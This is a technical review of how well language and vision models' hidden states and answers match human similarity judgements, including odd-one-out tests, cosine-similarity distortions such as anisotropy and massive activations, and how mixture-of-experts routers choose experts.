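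The two studies differ in their models, prompts and methods, so it is unclear exactly why their results for fine distinctions diverge. One plausible reason is that typicality does not depend on a single named property. Shani and colleagues suggest that people find robins typical because of a combination of size, flight, song and other properties. A hidden state could contain all of these while plain cosine similarity weights them quite differently from people. If so, the weak typicality scores would reflect how the vectors are arranged more than missing knowledge.

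Shani and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do and lose nuance as a result. They based it on a score for any grouping C of the items X, where lower is better:

L = I(X; C) + β · (1/|X|) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} ‖eᵢ − ē_c‖²

The first term is the number of bits we learn about an item's identity from knowing its group. If eight items form two groups of four, learning the group halves the possibilities, which is one bit. The second term is the average squared distance between an item's vector eᵢ and its group's mean ē_c. β, which they set to 1, controls the relative weight of the two terms. The models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories.

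This result is weak evidence about how people and models differ. The second term measures spread among the model's own vectors, and k-means groups the vectors to minimise that spread. Nobody chose the human categories to fit those vectors, so they would almost certainly have scored worse even if the model had represented every item as people do. The low typicality correlations are better evidence of a difference because this problem does not affect them.

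### What people see in objects

For the THINGS judgements, people compared photographs of objects instead of words. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a design in which the third object in each triplet supplies a context for comparing the other two. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food, but not if it is wine, which is more like milk than a tomato is.

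Hebart's group summarised the choices by giving each object a list of 66 numbers, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. The dot product sᵢⱼ of two lists measures the similarity of objects i and j, and the method assumes that people treat i and j as the matching pair with probability

P(i, j) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))

where k is the third object. If the three similarities are 3, 2 and 1, people should choose the first pair about 67% of the time, the second 24% and the third 9%. The fitting procedure adjusts the lists until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible.

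The dimensions are easier to interpret when most of the numbers are kept near zero. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), some labels describe what an object is or does, such as "animal-related", "food-related" and "transportation-related", while others describe how it looks, such as "red", "white" and "circular or round". Some, such as "wood-related or brown", do both. A model would need both kinds of information to match people on all 66 dimensions.

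*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), an early large comparison by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, tested image models against 1.46 million of the THINGS choices, made by 5,301 workers. The people who collected the data had also obtained 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets, and estimated from the disagreements that no model could predict more than about 67.2% of individual choices. According to a summary by Studdiford and colleagues, the training data and training objective strongly predicted how well image models matched people, while architecture and size had little effect.

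Researchers can give language models the same test without pictures. Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA3-70B's hidden states for the THINGS objects matched 52.4% of human choices. FastText matched 43.5% and the sense vectors 49.7%. The noise ceiling in this study was 67.7%.

The language model did worst where people had relied mainly on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by using the hidden states to predict the vectors fitted to human choices. The predictions were worst for the colour dimensions, followed by those for texture and shape. They compare this result with research on people blind from birth, who learn about colour largely by inference and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from sighted people's. Text may contain too little information about how things look, or may present it in a form that is inefficient to learn from.

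### Asking the models instead

The studies by Xu and colleagues and by Shani and colleagues measured vectors. Other researchers have posed the odd-one-out task to language models as a question, which tests their answers rather than their hidden states. Ramidi and Scharp describe the best-known example, in which Du and colleagues (2025) analysed 4.7 million judgements of the 1,854 THINGS objects. They collected such judgements from people, from ChatGPT-3.5, which handles text, and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images. They then fitted 66-dimensional vectors to each set of answers. The vectors fitted to the models' answers aligned strongly with the human ones, and their dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern".

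The fitting method tends to produce simple, non-negative dimensions whatever the source of the answers, so interpretable dimensions are not by themselves evidence that the models agree with people. The alignment with the vectors fitted to human choices is better evidence, but it is based on the two models' answers and doesn't show how they arrange their hidden states. Both models are also several generations old.

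Studdiford and colleagues asked which features of a model make its answers more human. They fitted 30-dimensional vectors for 128 objects to the answers of each of their 77 models, then rotated, scaled and shifted these vectors to match the human ones as closely as possible. They scored each model by R², the share of the variation in the human vectors that the model's vectors explained. Taken one at a time, many features correlated with a higher score, including more parameters (0.45), more training text (0.33) and wider internal vectors (0.54).

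Large models tend to have all of these features at once, so the researchers fitted a regression that estimates each feature's contribution while holding the others constant. Training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of agreement with people. Wider vectors, wider feed-forward networks and the ability to process longer texts also predicted agreement, but the number of parameters and the amount of training text explained nothing further. Training on images as well as text was associated with lower agreement. The abstract also lists the width of the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, as a strong predictor, but it was not significant in this regression. The study is correlational, and Studdiford and colleagues caution that it included few multimodal or mixture-of-experts models.

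A few developers had released their models at several stages of training, which allowed a more direct comparison. On average, R² was 0.27 for models that had only learned to predict text, 0.33 after training on example answers, 0.37 after training on preferences between answers and 0.36 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. But individual models varied a good deal, and in the last stage R² rose from 0.35 to 0.42 for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 0.36 to 0.24 for OLMo 7B. The comparison included only four models, so the averages are weak evidence at best.

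The data cannot show whether instruction training makes the geometry of a model's hidden states more human. A model trained only to predict text may answer erratically when a prompt asks which of two items is more like a third, and erratic answers produce poorly fitting vectors even if the hidden states arrange the objects exactly as people do. Consistent with this, R² had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on a test of following instructions. To tell whether instruction training changes the geometry or only the answers, one would have to compare the same model's hidden states before and after the training.

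Agreement with human judgements was higher for furniture and containers than for animals and food. It was also higher for concrete objects and typical members of a category, and lower for words with several meanings. The main results held for 213 emotion words too, so they extend beyond objects that can be photographed.

Models with greater general ability tended to agree more with people, but there were exceptions. Scores on BigBench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, correlated with R² at 0.74, yet several open models had higher R² than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored far better on that benchmark. FastText, a tiny model by comparison, also did notably well. This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues, who found FastText well behind LLaMA3-70B on the same database. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues used hidden states from prompts full of definitions, while Studdiford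 and colleagues used short answers about bare words. Shani and colleagues, who also used bare words, found the older word vectors competitive too.

### Fine distinctions between rocks

Sanders and colleagues used 360 rock photographs, which are harder to separate than objects as different as a lion and a bathtub because they all show the same broad kind of thing. The researchers asked several vision-language models, which accept images and text, to rate the visual similarity of each pair from 1 to 9, and compared these ratings with people's judgements. CLIP and ordinary image classifiers cannot answer such a question, so for these the researchers compared people's judgements with distances between the models' vectors.

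For each model, the researchers built an eight-dimensional map of the rocks and rotated it to match a human map, whose dimensions include lightness, grain size and shininess. GPT-4o's map correlated with the human map at about 0.93 on lightness, 0.86 on grain size and 0.91 on shininess. Hue, from red to green, was the hardest dimension to match. The best vision-language model on hue, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 0.75, and GPT-4o reached 0.32. The vectors from one CLIP model reached 0.09, and those from a classifier about 0.01.

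A model could score low on a dimension even when its ratings contained that information. When Sanders and colleagues used ten dimensions instead of eight for GPT-4o's map, its correlation on hue rose to 0.80. The model's ratings had evidently reflected hue all along, but less strongly than people's did, so the eight-dimensional map did not capture it.

The researchers also tested whether the maps could predict how people sorted 120 rocks into 10 categories. They used Nosofsky's exemplar theory, which holds that a person is more likely to put a rock in a category if it is similar to the members they remember. Maps from the ratings of GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout predicted people's choices better than a map from human similarity ratings, probably because the sparse human ratings were noisier than the models' ratings.

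So at least some models can make fine distinctions that match people's, when the researcher asks for ratings and averages out the noise. CLIP and the classifiers did worse, but they are different models with different training, so their results do not prove that hidden states match people's judgements less well than answers do. The study did not compare any model's answers with its own vectors.

### Does context help?

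All the comparisons of vectors so far give each pair of items a single similarity, but Tversky's experiments with countries showed that this is too rigid to describe people's judgements. Born and colleagues tested how much this rigidity weakens the match with human judgements, using vectors from three image models. DINOv2 had learned from unlabelled images, SigLIP from images with captions, and ViT from images with category labels. They also tested a second version of each model, which a team including several of the same researchers had already trained to match human similarity judgements.

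The add-on computes the similarity of images i and j in the context of an image c as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the images' vectors after a learned adjustment that is the same in every context. The matrix A_c depends on the context image. It picks out 16 or 32 directions in the 768-dimensional space and ignores the rest, so a picture of a deer can give more weight to the directions that separate animals from other things. This is close to Nosofsky's attention weights, except that the directions need not be axes that anyone has named in advance.

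To see what context adds, the researchers also trained a version with the fixed adjustment but without A_c. The table gives the percentage of human choices each version matched.

| Image model | Original vectors | Trained, no context | Trained, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
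| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Context added about 7 to 10 percentage points in every row. It helped the human-aligned versions as much as the originals, so earlier training on human judgements had not made it redundant. This makes sense because that training changed each image's vector but left it the same in every context, and a fixed vector cannot group a horse-drawn cart with animals in one context and with vehicles in another.

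The gain is less impressive than it first appears because of how the researchers obtained the human choices. Participants saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like the central one. Born and colleagues turned each trial into six triplets, each with the two chosen images and one of the other six, and counted the unchosen image as the odd one out. They used the central image as the context. A model without context therefore had to predict the choice without seeing the image that people had compared the others with, so it would be surprising if supplying that image did not help. The study does not test a simpler rule that picks whichever of the three images is least similar to the central one. That comparison would show how much the reweighting itself contributes. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen images are more similar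 to each other than to the rest, which participants were not asked to judge.

The method also answers only part of Tversky's objection. Swapping i and j leaves s(i, j | c) unchanged, so the method cannot reproduce the asymmetry between North Korea and China. Born and colleagues note that tasks with a reference item would need an asymmetric measure. The similarity of two images also does not depend on the third image in the triplet, so the method cannot capture shifts like the one Tversky found when he replaced Poland with Norway in the question about Austria.

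### How far below the ceiling?

The odd-one-out result for LLaMA3-70B gives the clearest comparison with a noise ceiling. The hidden states of this language model, which has never seen an image, matched 52.4% of people's choices about photographs. Guessing yields 33.3%, and the ceiling, which reflects how predictable the choices are, is 67.7%. The model therefore covered about 56% of the distance from chance to the ceiling, compared with about 48% for the sense vectors and 30% for FastText.

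Most of those judgements concern broad differences. Three objects drawn at random from 1,854 will seldom include two as similar as a guitar and a banjo, so the score does not measure how well the model orders instruments among themselves. The single-property ratings are a better test of this. Their median correlation was 0.82, while two halves of the human raters agreed with each other at 0.95. Xu and colleagues corrected for this small amount of noise and obtained a median of 0.87. Agreement on fine distinctions can therefore also come quite close to the limit set by noise in the human ratings, provided the researcher names the property.

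The other scores are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.78 on SimLex-999 but no ceiling, so it is unclear how far this falls below the best achievable score. For the broad categories, the models' adjusted mutual information is 0.55. The maximum is 1, but that is too strict a target. McCloskey and Glucksberg showed that people treat membership of many categories as a matter of degree, and no single grouping can agree perfectly with everyone. The typicality correlations also have no stated ceiling, but values below 0.15 leave most of the variation in the ratings unexplained under any reasonable estimate of the noise.

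For similarity judged in context, Born and colleagues had only one answer per trial, so they could not measure disagreement directly. They instead estimated an upper bound on how often a model could match people's choices by pooling trials whose images belonged to the same classes, which treats any two pictures of a canoe, for example, as interchangeable. The THINGS ceiling does not apply here, because a reference image makes the question more definite and the answers easier to predict. The best context-sensitive model matched 68.7% of choices, which is already above that ceiling.

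## Why can distances mislead when the information is there?

Hidden states can contain what people know about an object even when the distances between them fit human judgements poorly. The weak typicality scores that Shani and colleagues found may be an example. Part of the reason is probably that several things that have little to do with meaning strongly affect cosine similarity.

### A direction that all the vectors share

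The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their dot product is 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The difference between the two vectors has not changed, so their Euclidean distance is the same.

Adding the same offset to every vector can also change which neighbour is nearest by cosine similarity. For example, (1, 0) is closer to (3, 0) than to (1, 1). If we add (3, 3) to all three, the cosines become 0.984 and 0.990, which reverses the order.

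Language models have shared directions of this kind. A set of vectors is anisotropic if the vectors point in some directions more than others. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen words in different sentences, which would be about 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone and proposed subtracting the average for random words from any other cosine. If two uses of a word have a cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the two uses are unusually far apart. This correction makes single values easier to interpret, but it cannot change a rank correlation with human ratings because it subtracts the same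 number from every pair.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports anisotropy well beyond the models of 2019, in transformers for almost every kind of data, and links it to attention. During training, the vectors that attention compares drift along a common direction, which lets attention concentrate sharply on a few tokens.

Embeddings of random sentences appear less similar to each other in more recent models than in GPT-2. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found an average cosine between random sentences of 0.57 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.47 for Mistral-7B, against 0.996 for GPT-2. The comparison is rough because Parupudi averaged GPT-2's token vectors but used only the last token's vector for the other two models.

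The shared direction does not always grow stronger with depth. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, measured how strongly the hidden states within a text align with a single direction in two mixture-of-experts models, Trinity-Mini and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. This alignment increased through the layers of gpt-oss-20b but not through those of Trinity-Mini. The models had different optimisers and load-balancing methods, so the comparison cannot show what caused the difference.

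A high average cosine is not necessarily harmful. E5-large is trained to give sentences with similar meanings a high cosine. Random pairs of sentences still have an average cosine of 0.70, yet Parupudi found that no simple alternative improved on cosine by a useful margin for models like this one. A shared direction narrows the range of cosines but can still leave them in the right order.

### A few coordinates that dominate the rest

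The order of similarities is distorted more when a few coordinates are both very large and very variable. Cosine similarity is the sum of xₘyₘ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) over all coordinates m.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity, averaging over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99%. They concluded that the narrow cone in which the vectors seem to lie is mostly the product of these few "rogue" dimensions and not a property of the whole space.

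They then removed the dominant coordinates and compared the cosines before and after. When they removed one coordinate from the second-to-last layer of BERT, the new cosines explained only about 5% of the variation in the old ones, so most of the apparent pattern of similarity had come from that coordinate. For Word2Vec, which has no dominant coordinates, the figure was over 99%.

The rogue coordinates in these models responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with about 0.6 for tokens elsewhere. This can easily spoil a comparison with human word ratings if a researcher gives the model each word on its own and the model adds no start marker, because every word is then in first position.

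Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found extreme values at the same locations in larger models. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry in the hidden states was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. A short text had at most four of these massive activations, always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Mixtral had entries of up to 7,100, some of them at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

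Massive activations carry almost no information about the text, but the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When they replaced each value with its average over many texts, accuracy did not change. The values therefore work as constants. They draw attention towards the tokens that hold them. When Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit constants in the attention mechanism, the models did not develop massive activations.

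Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing the dominant coordinates in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the model's predictions. This seems to conflict with the result from Sun and colleagues, probably because the two studies intervened in different layers. Sun and colleagues changed the values in the layer where they first appear, and attention in many later layers depends on them. By the last layer, only the prediction still depends on them.

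Newer models still have massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes entries in Google's Gemma 3 that exceed about 65,500, the largest value a common 16-bit number format can hold. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward network. When that coordinate passes a threshold, the network's output becomes massive.

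Word frequency also distorts cosines. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reports that cosines between BERT vectors understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements, even after allowing for words with several meanings.

### When training leaves the scale open

A model can make excellent predictions even when the cosine similarities between its embeddings are arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for linear recommendation models, which use the dot product of a user vector and an item vector to predict whether the user will choose the item.

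Suppose that two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Multiply the first entry of every item vector by 10 and divide the first entry of every user vector by 10. Every dot product between a user and an item stays the same, and so does every prediction. But the items are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Dividing the item entries by 10 instead, and multiplying the user entries, gives −0.98. In matrix form, the predictions depend only on the product ABᵀ, and

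ABᵀ = (AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ)

for any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal. The rows of B are the item vectors, so D changes their cosines but not what the model predicts.

Whether training determines D depends on how it penalises large weights. If the penalty applies only to the product ABᵀ, any D is equally good. With as many dimensions as items, one such D gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. If the penalty applies separately to the user vectors and the item vectors, much as ordinary weight decay does, training leaves only rotations undetermined, and these do not change cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best guide to meaning.

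The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may have different penalties. A transformer does not have quite the same freedom to rescale its dimensions, since its normalisation steps depend on the relative size of the entries. LLaMA3-70B's cosines also agree with SimLex-999 too well to be arbitrary. The argument still shows that good predictions alone are no reason to trust a model's cosines.

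### How meaning changes with depth

The first layers of a language model mostly reflect which token is present, and the last layers turn the hidden state into a prediction of the next token. Sentences with the same meaning can be far apart in either group of layers.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) measured this in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The study used about 2,000 short English sentences, such as "We must carefully observe the rules". Each had a paraphrase ("The rules must be followed with care") and a partner with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning ("We can barely see the stars"). The researchers tested whether, when two sentences are nearest neighbours, their paraphrases are also close together, and did the same for their partners. A score of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that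 the nearest neighbours always match.

The score for grammatical partners was above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers kept the tokens' order. The score for paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, gave broadly similar results, though in Gemma the agreement on meaning came earlier and then dipped.

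Acevedo and colleagues also tested whether grammar interferes with similarity of meaning. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammatical pattern and removed the direction of that average from each sentence's vector. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the pattern fell from 85% to 10%, while the correct paraphrase was among the three sentences with the highest cosines 90% of the time, up from 85%. Removing the direction for an unrelated pattern produced no such gain. In this test, at least, grammatical form had made the cosines slightly less accurate as a measure of similarity in meaning. However, the same removal lowered the score based on nearest neighbours in the middle layers, so the two kinds of information are not fully separate.

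*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) made a wider comparison, testing every layer of several models on 32 tasks that involve classifying, clustering or ranking texts. On nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last layer, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. The best layer was often about halfway through the network.

The last layers may still contain the same information as the middle ones. Timkey and van Schijndel found that agreement with human word ratings fell in the late layers of their models, but after they corrected for the dominant coordinates, those layers did as well as the middle ones or better. It is unclear how much of the gap in newer models the same correction would remove.

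### What the usual repairs recover

The simplest fix is centring, which subtracts the average hidden state from every vector. This removes a shared vector exactly only if the remaining parts of the vectors average to zero. The average of (4, 3) and (3, 4) is (3.5, 3.5), and subtracting it leaves two opposite vectors with a cosine of −1, not the 0 they had before the shared vector was added. The average should therefore come from a large and varied sample of text. Centring the vectors for a set of animals on their own average would also remove whatever all the animals have in common.

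Timkey and van Schijndel tested centring against four sets of human ratings, including SimLex-999. Centring substantially improved agreement with the ratings in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it moves the dominant coordinates towards zero without making them vary less. Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, worked best. It brought the cosines closer to human ratings in every layer except the early layers of BERT. Replacing the entries of each vector with their ranks helped in every layer of every model, though often by less.

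Whitening goes further than standardising. If μ is the average hidden state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, the whitened vector is

z = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

All directions then have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The earlier toy example shows what this does and does not achieve. Its vectors were dog (10, 1), wolf (−10, 1), leash (10, −1) and car (−10, −1), and only the second entry separated animals from artefacts.

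| Repair | Cosine of dog and wolf | Cosine of dog and leash |
|---|---|---|
| None, or centring | −0.98 | 0.98 |
| Whitening | 0 | 0 |
| Removing the direction with the most variance | 1 | −1 |

Whitening stops the first entry from dominating, but it does not identify the second entry as the one people care about. Removing the first entry gives the right answer here only because that entry was irrelevant. If it had separated animals from artefacts, removing it would have destroyed that information.

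Whitening can also erase the geometry. If the researcher computes Σ from the compared items alone, and there are no more items than dimensions, whitening normally gives every pair the same cosine, −1/(n − 1) for n items. This would happen with the 1,854 THINGS objects in any model whose hidden states have 2,000 entries or more. Kornblith and colleagues proved a closely related result about measures that ignore every invertible linear map. To avoid the problem, the researcher has to compute the statistics from a much larger body of text, as with centring.

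Parupudi measured how removing the strongest directions affected 19 models, using seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels for similarity, paraphrase or logical entailment. In nine models, one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance (15% in Qwen2.5-7B). Removing one direction raised the average correlation between these models' cosine similarities and the labels from 0.324 to 0.364, and removing ten raised it to 0.417. In the other ten models, removing ten directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because their strongest directions carried useful information.

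As a control, Parupudi removed ten random directions. In the nine models with dominant coordinates, the best alternative measures had outperformed cosine by 0.055. Removing the ten strongest directions eliminated 87% of this advantage, while removing random ones eliminated only 10%, so the strongest directions were responsible for most of cosine's disadvantage. But even after their removal, the nine models' correlations remained well below those of the other ten models, which averaged 0.602 with no directions removed. Most of those ten had been trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, and removing a few directions does not replace that training.

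No single measure of anisotropy can determine which directions to remove. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes this point about IsoScore*, which depends only on the variance along each direction. Two spaces can therefore have the same score even when their strongest directions carry quite different information.

### Choosing a repair by looking at human data

Researchers can compute μ, Σ and the strongest directions from ordinary text, without human ratings. If they also fix the method in advance, the comparison with people is still a fair test of the model, but it tests the repaired geometry, not the raw one.

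Once the ratings influence the choice of repair, however, the highest score will be partly luck, as in any search for the best layer. Testing four repairs on 32 layers gives 128 scores. Varying the number of directions removed adds more, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that their results depended heavily on that number. The remedy is again to hold out items for the final score.

Reweighting the coordinates gives far more freedom. Suppose a researcher models the similarity of x and y as Σₘ wₘxₘyₘ and can choose any weights, including negative ones. If the hidden states have 4,096 entries, the 999 ratings in SimLex-999 give 999 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Such a system almost always has an exact solution, even if the ratings are shuffled at random. A perfect fit would therefore not be evidence about the model. Accurate predictions for new words would show only that the information is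 in the hidden states, as with other fitted probes.

The raw geometry still matters for some purposes. For example, the router in a mixture-of-experts model receives the hidden state after the layer's own normalisation, but without any of these corrections.

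## How does a router turn hidden states into a choice of experts?

The router is a single matrix multiplication, g = P h, so we can work out by hand when two tokens will share experts. Wang and colleagues start from this formula, but it supports a weaker claim than the conclusion in their abstract, that hidden-state similarity is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity in expert use.

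### Why close hidden states get close logits

If two tokens have hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ, their logits differ by PΔ, where Δ = hᵢ − hⱼ, because the router is linear. The size of this difference, ‖PΔ‖, is at most ‖P‖ ‖Δ‖, where ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can stretch any vector. Two tokens with nearly the same hidden state therefore get nearly the same logits.

Proposition 1 in the paper refines this bound by considering where hidden states actually lie. Collect the hidden states of many tokens and find the r perpendicular directions that account for as much as possible of their total squared length. Let Π be the projection that keeps the part of a vector along these main directions and discards the rest. Any difference Δ is then the sum of ΠΔ and (I − Π)Δ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiply both parts by P. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, which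 gives

‖P hᵢ − P hⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The first factor on the right, which Wang and colleagues call router-data alignment, is the router's largest possible response to a unit-length step within the main directions. It is close to zero if the router's rows are nearly perpendicular to those directions. The second factor is the distance between the two tokens within the main directions. The last term, the residual, covers any response to the remaining directions.

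Wang and colleagues checked the bound on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with r set to 1,200. Differences between tokens lay almost entirely within the main directions. The refined bound was only a little tighter than the simple one, because training had already aligned the router with those directions. The actual differences in logits were far below both bounds. The alignment term seems to matter when the input is unusual. When the researchers reversed or shuffled the tokens of 16 web texts, the highest probability that the router assigned to any expert fell. They attribute this to weaker alignment between the router and the scrambled text.

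They also plotted pairs of tokens from the middle layer of five models, with the distance between hidden states on the horizontal axis and the distance between logits on the vertical axis. The points form a rough triangle because tokens with close hidden states also have close logits, while tokens with more distant hidden states may have logits that are far apart or nearly identical. A few outliers come from the massive activation at the first token.

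The triangle's sloping upper edge is not evidence of what routers learn, because a matrix of random numbers would satisfy the same inequality. The pairs at the lower right, which have very different hidden states but similar logits, are more informative.

### Close states can go to different experts

For example, a router with two experts might have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), in a layer that keeps only the top expert (k = 1).

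| Token | Hidden state | Logits | Chosen expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.9, 0) | (1, 0.9) | 1 |
| B | (0.9, 1, 0) | (0.9, 1) | 2 |
| C | (1, 0.9, 5) | (1, 0.9) | 1 |

A and B are 0.14 apart and have a cosine of 0.99, yet they go to different experts. Proposition 1 still holds, because it bounds the distance between their logits, which is also only 0.14. But the layer chooses experts by ranking the logits, and when logits are nearly tied, a tiny change can alter the ranking.

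We can calculate how large a change is safe. Let γ be the gap between the lowest logit that a token's selected experts receive and the highest logit among the rest. If no logit changes by as much as γ/2, the lowest selected expert cannot fall far enough, nor the best unselected one rise far enough, for them to trade places. Both Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, and *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) prove this. Each logit is a dot product with a router row, so two tokens are certain to get the same experts if

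‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ < γ / (2 max ‖pₑ‖)

where γ is the gap for one of the two tokens and max ‖pₑ‖ is the length of the longest router row. For token A, γ is 0.1 and the rows have length 1, so the safe distance is 0.05, and B lies outside it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adding 10 to every logit, for example, changes no choice. Even when the top-k sets agree, a limit on how many tokens an expert may accept can still change which experts run.

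The safe distance depends on the token, so no single similarity threshold guarantees the same route. This matters more when near-ties are common. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, counted a decision as a near-tie when γ was less than 1% of the spread of that token's scores. Early in training, 2.7% of decisions were near-ties in a model with 8 experts per layer, and 23.3% were in a model with 64. Each model had only about 25 million parameters, so the rates may be quite different in large models.

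Xin also trained models repeatedly from the same starting weights and data, changing only how the work was divided among processors. This changes the order in which the processors add numbers, and so the rounding. At the eighth training step, the decisions that differed between runs were almost all near-ties. By the end, 92% of decisions differed in the 16-expert model, though its loss was practically unchanged. Near-ties alone don't account for that figure, because by then the runs had different weights, and a decision counted as different if even one of the four chosen experts had changed.

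When Wang and colleagues kept 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in the hidden states and recomputed the logits, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes are probably swaps between two experts that the layer selects anyway. Even so, directions that contribute almost nothing to the distance between tokens can affect the ranking of experts.

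A change in the last selected expert often has a limited effect, because that expert has the smallest weight of the k, at most 1/k when the weights sum to 1. Xin also suggests that many small experts are largely interchangeable. But *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) attributes instability in reinforcement learning for these models mainly to differences in routing between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it. It addresses this by recording the routes during generation and reusing them in training.

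### Distant states can go to the same expert

Token C is 5 units from token A and has a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with it, yet the two have identical logits. Both router rows have a zero in the third entry, so the third entry of a hidden state can take any value without affecting the choice.

When a router has fewer experts than the hidden state has dimensions, the hidden state can change in some directions without affecting the choice of experts. Adding the same amount to all logits changes neither their ranking nor the softmax weights, so only differences between router rows matter. With N experts, these differences span at most N − 1 dimensions. OLMoE, an open model, has 64 experts per layer and 2,048-dimensional hidden states, so at most 63 independent directions affect its choice of experts at a given layer.

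In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) use this fact to split each hidden state into a control signal, which determines the routing, and a perpendicular content channel, which does not affect it. Across six model architectures, they found that the content channel preserved surface features such as the text's language and the token's identity and position. The experts still receive the whole hidden state, so the same expert can produce quite different outputs for A and C.

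The directions that dominate distances between hidden states are often not the ones that determine the routing. Labzin and colleagues compared the two sets of directions in four models. For OLMoE, they reduced each hidden state to 63 coordinates, along either the router's directions or the 63 directions in which the hidden states vary most, and trained a decoder to recover the router's logits from each set. Decoding from the router's directions recovered 99.8% of the chosen experts, compared with 66.9% from the directions of greatest variation. In Phi-tiny-MoE, which has 16 experts per layer, the figures were 98.9% and 40.5%. A cosine computed over the whole hidden state, as in most comparisons with human judgements, may therefore depend largely on directions that hardly affect the choice of experts.

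Tokens can therefore use similar experts without having similar hidden states, as token C and the lower right of the scatter plot show. Similar hidden states guarantee similar logits, but not the same selection of experts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that tokens with different hidden states can activate similar experts, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. They do establish that the hidden state is the router's only source of information about a token, so two tokens that get different logits from the same router must have different hidden states.

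The relationship is also more regular for whole texts, where the effects of individual near-ties can average out. Wang and colleagues compared 100 web texts and 100 mathematical texts at the middle layer of five models. Texts with similar average hidden states tended to use the experts in similar proportions, though some models again showed the triangular pattern.

### How training sets the router's rows

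The bound takes the router matrix P as given. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) study how training produces P in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. They find that a router row and the expert it selects are trained on the same tokens.

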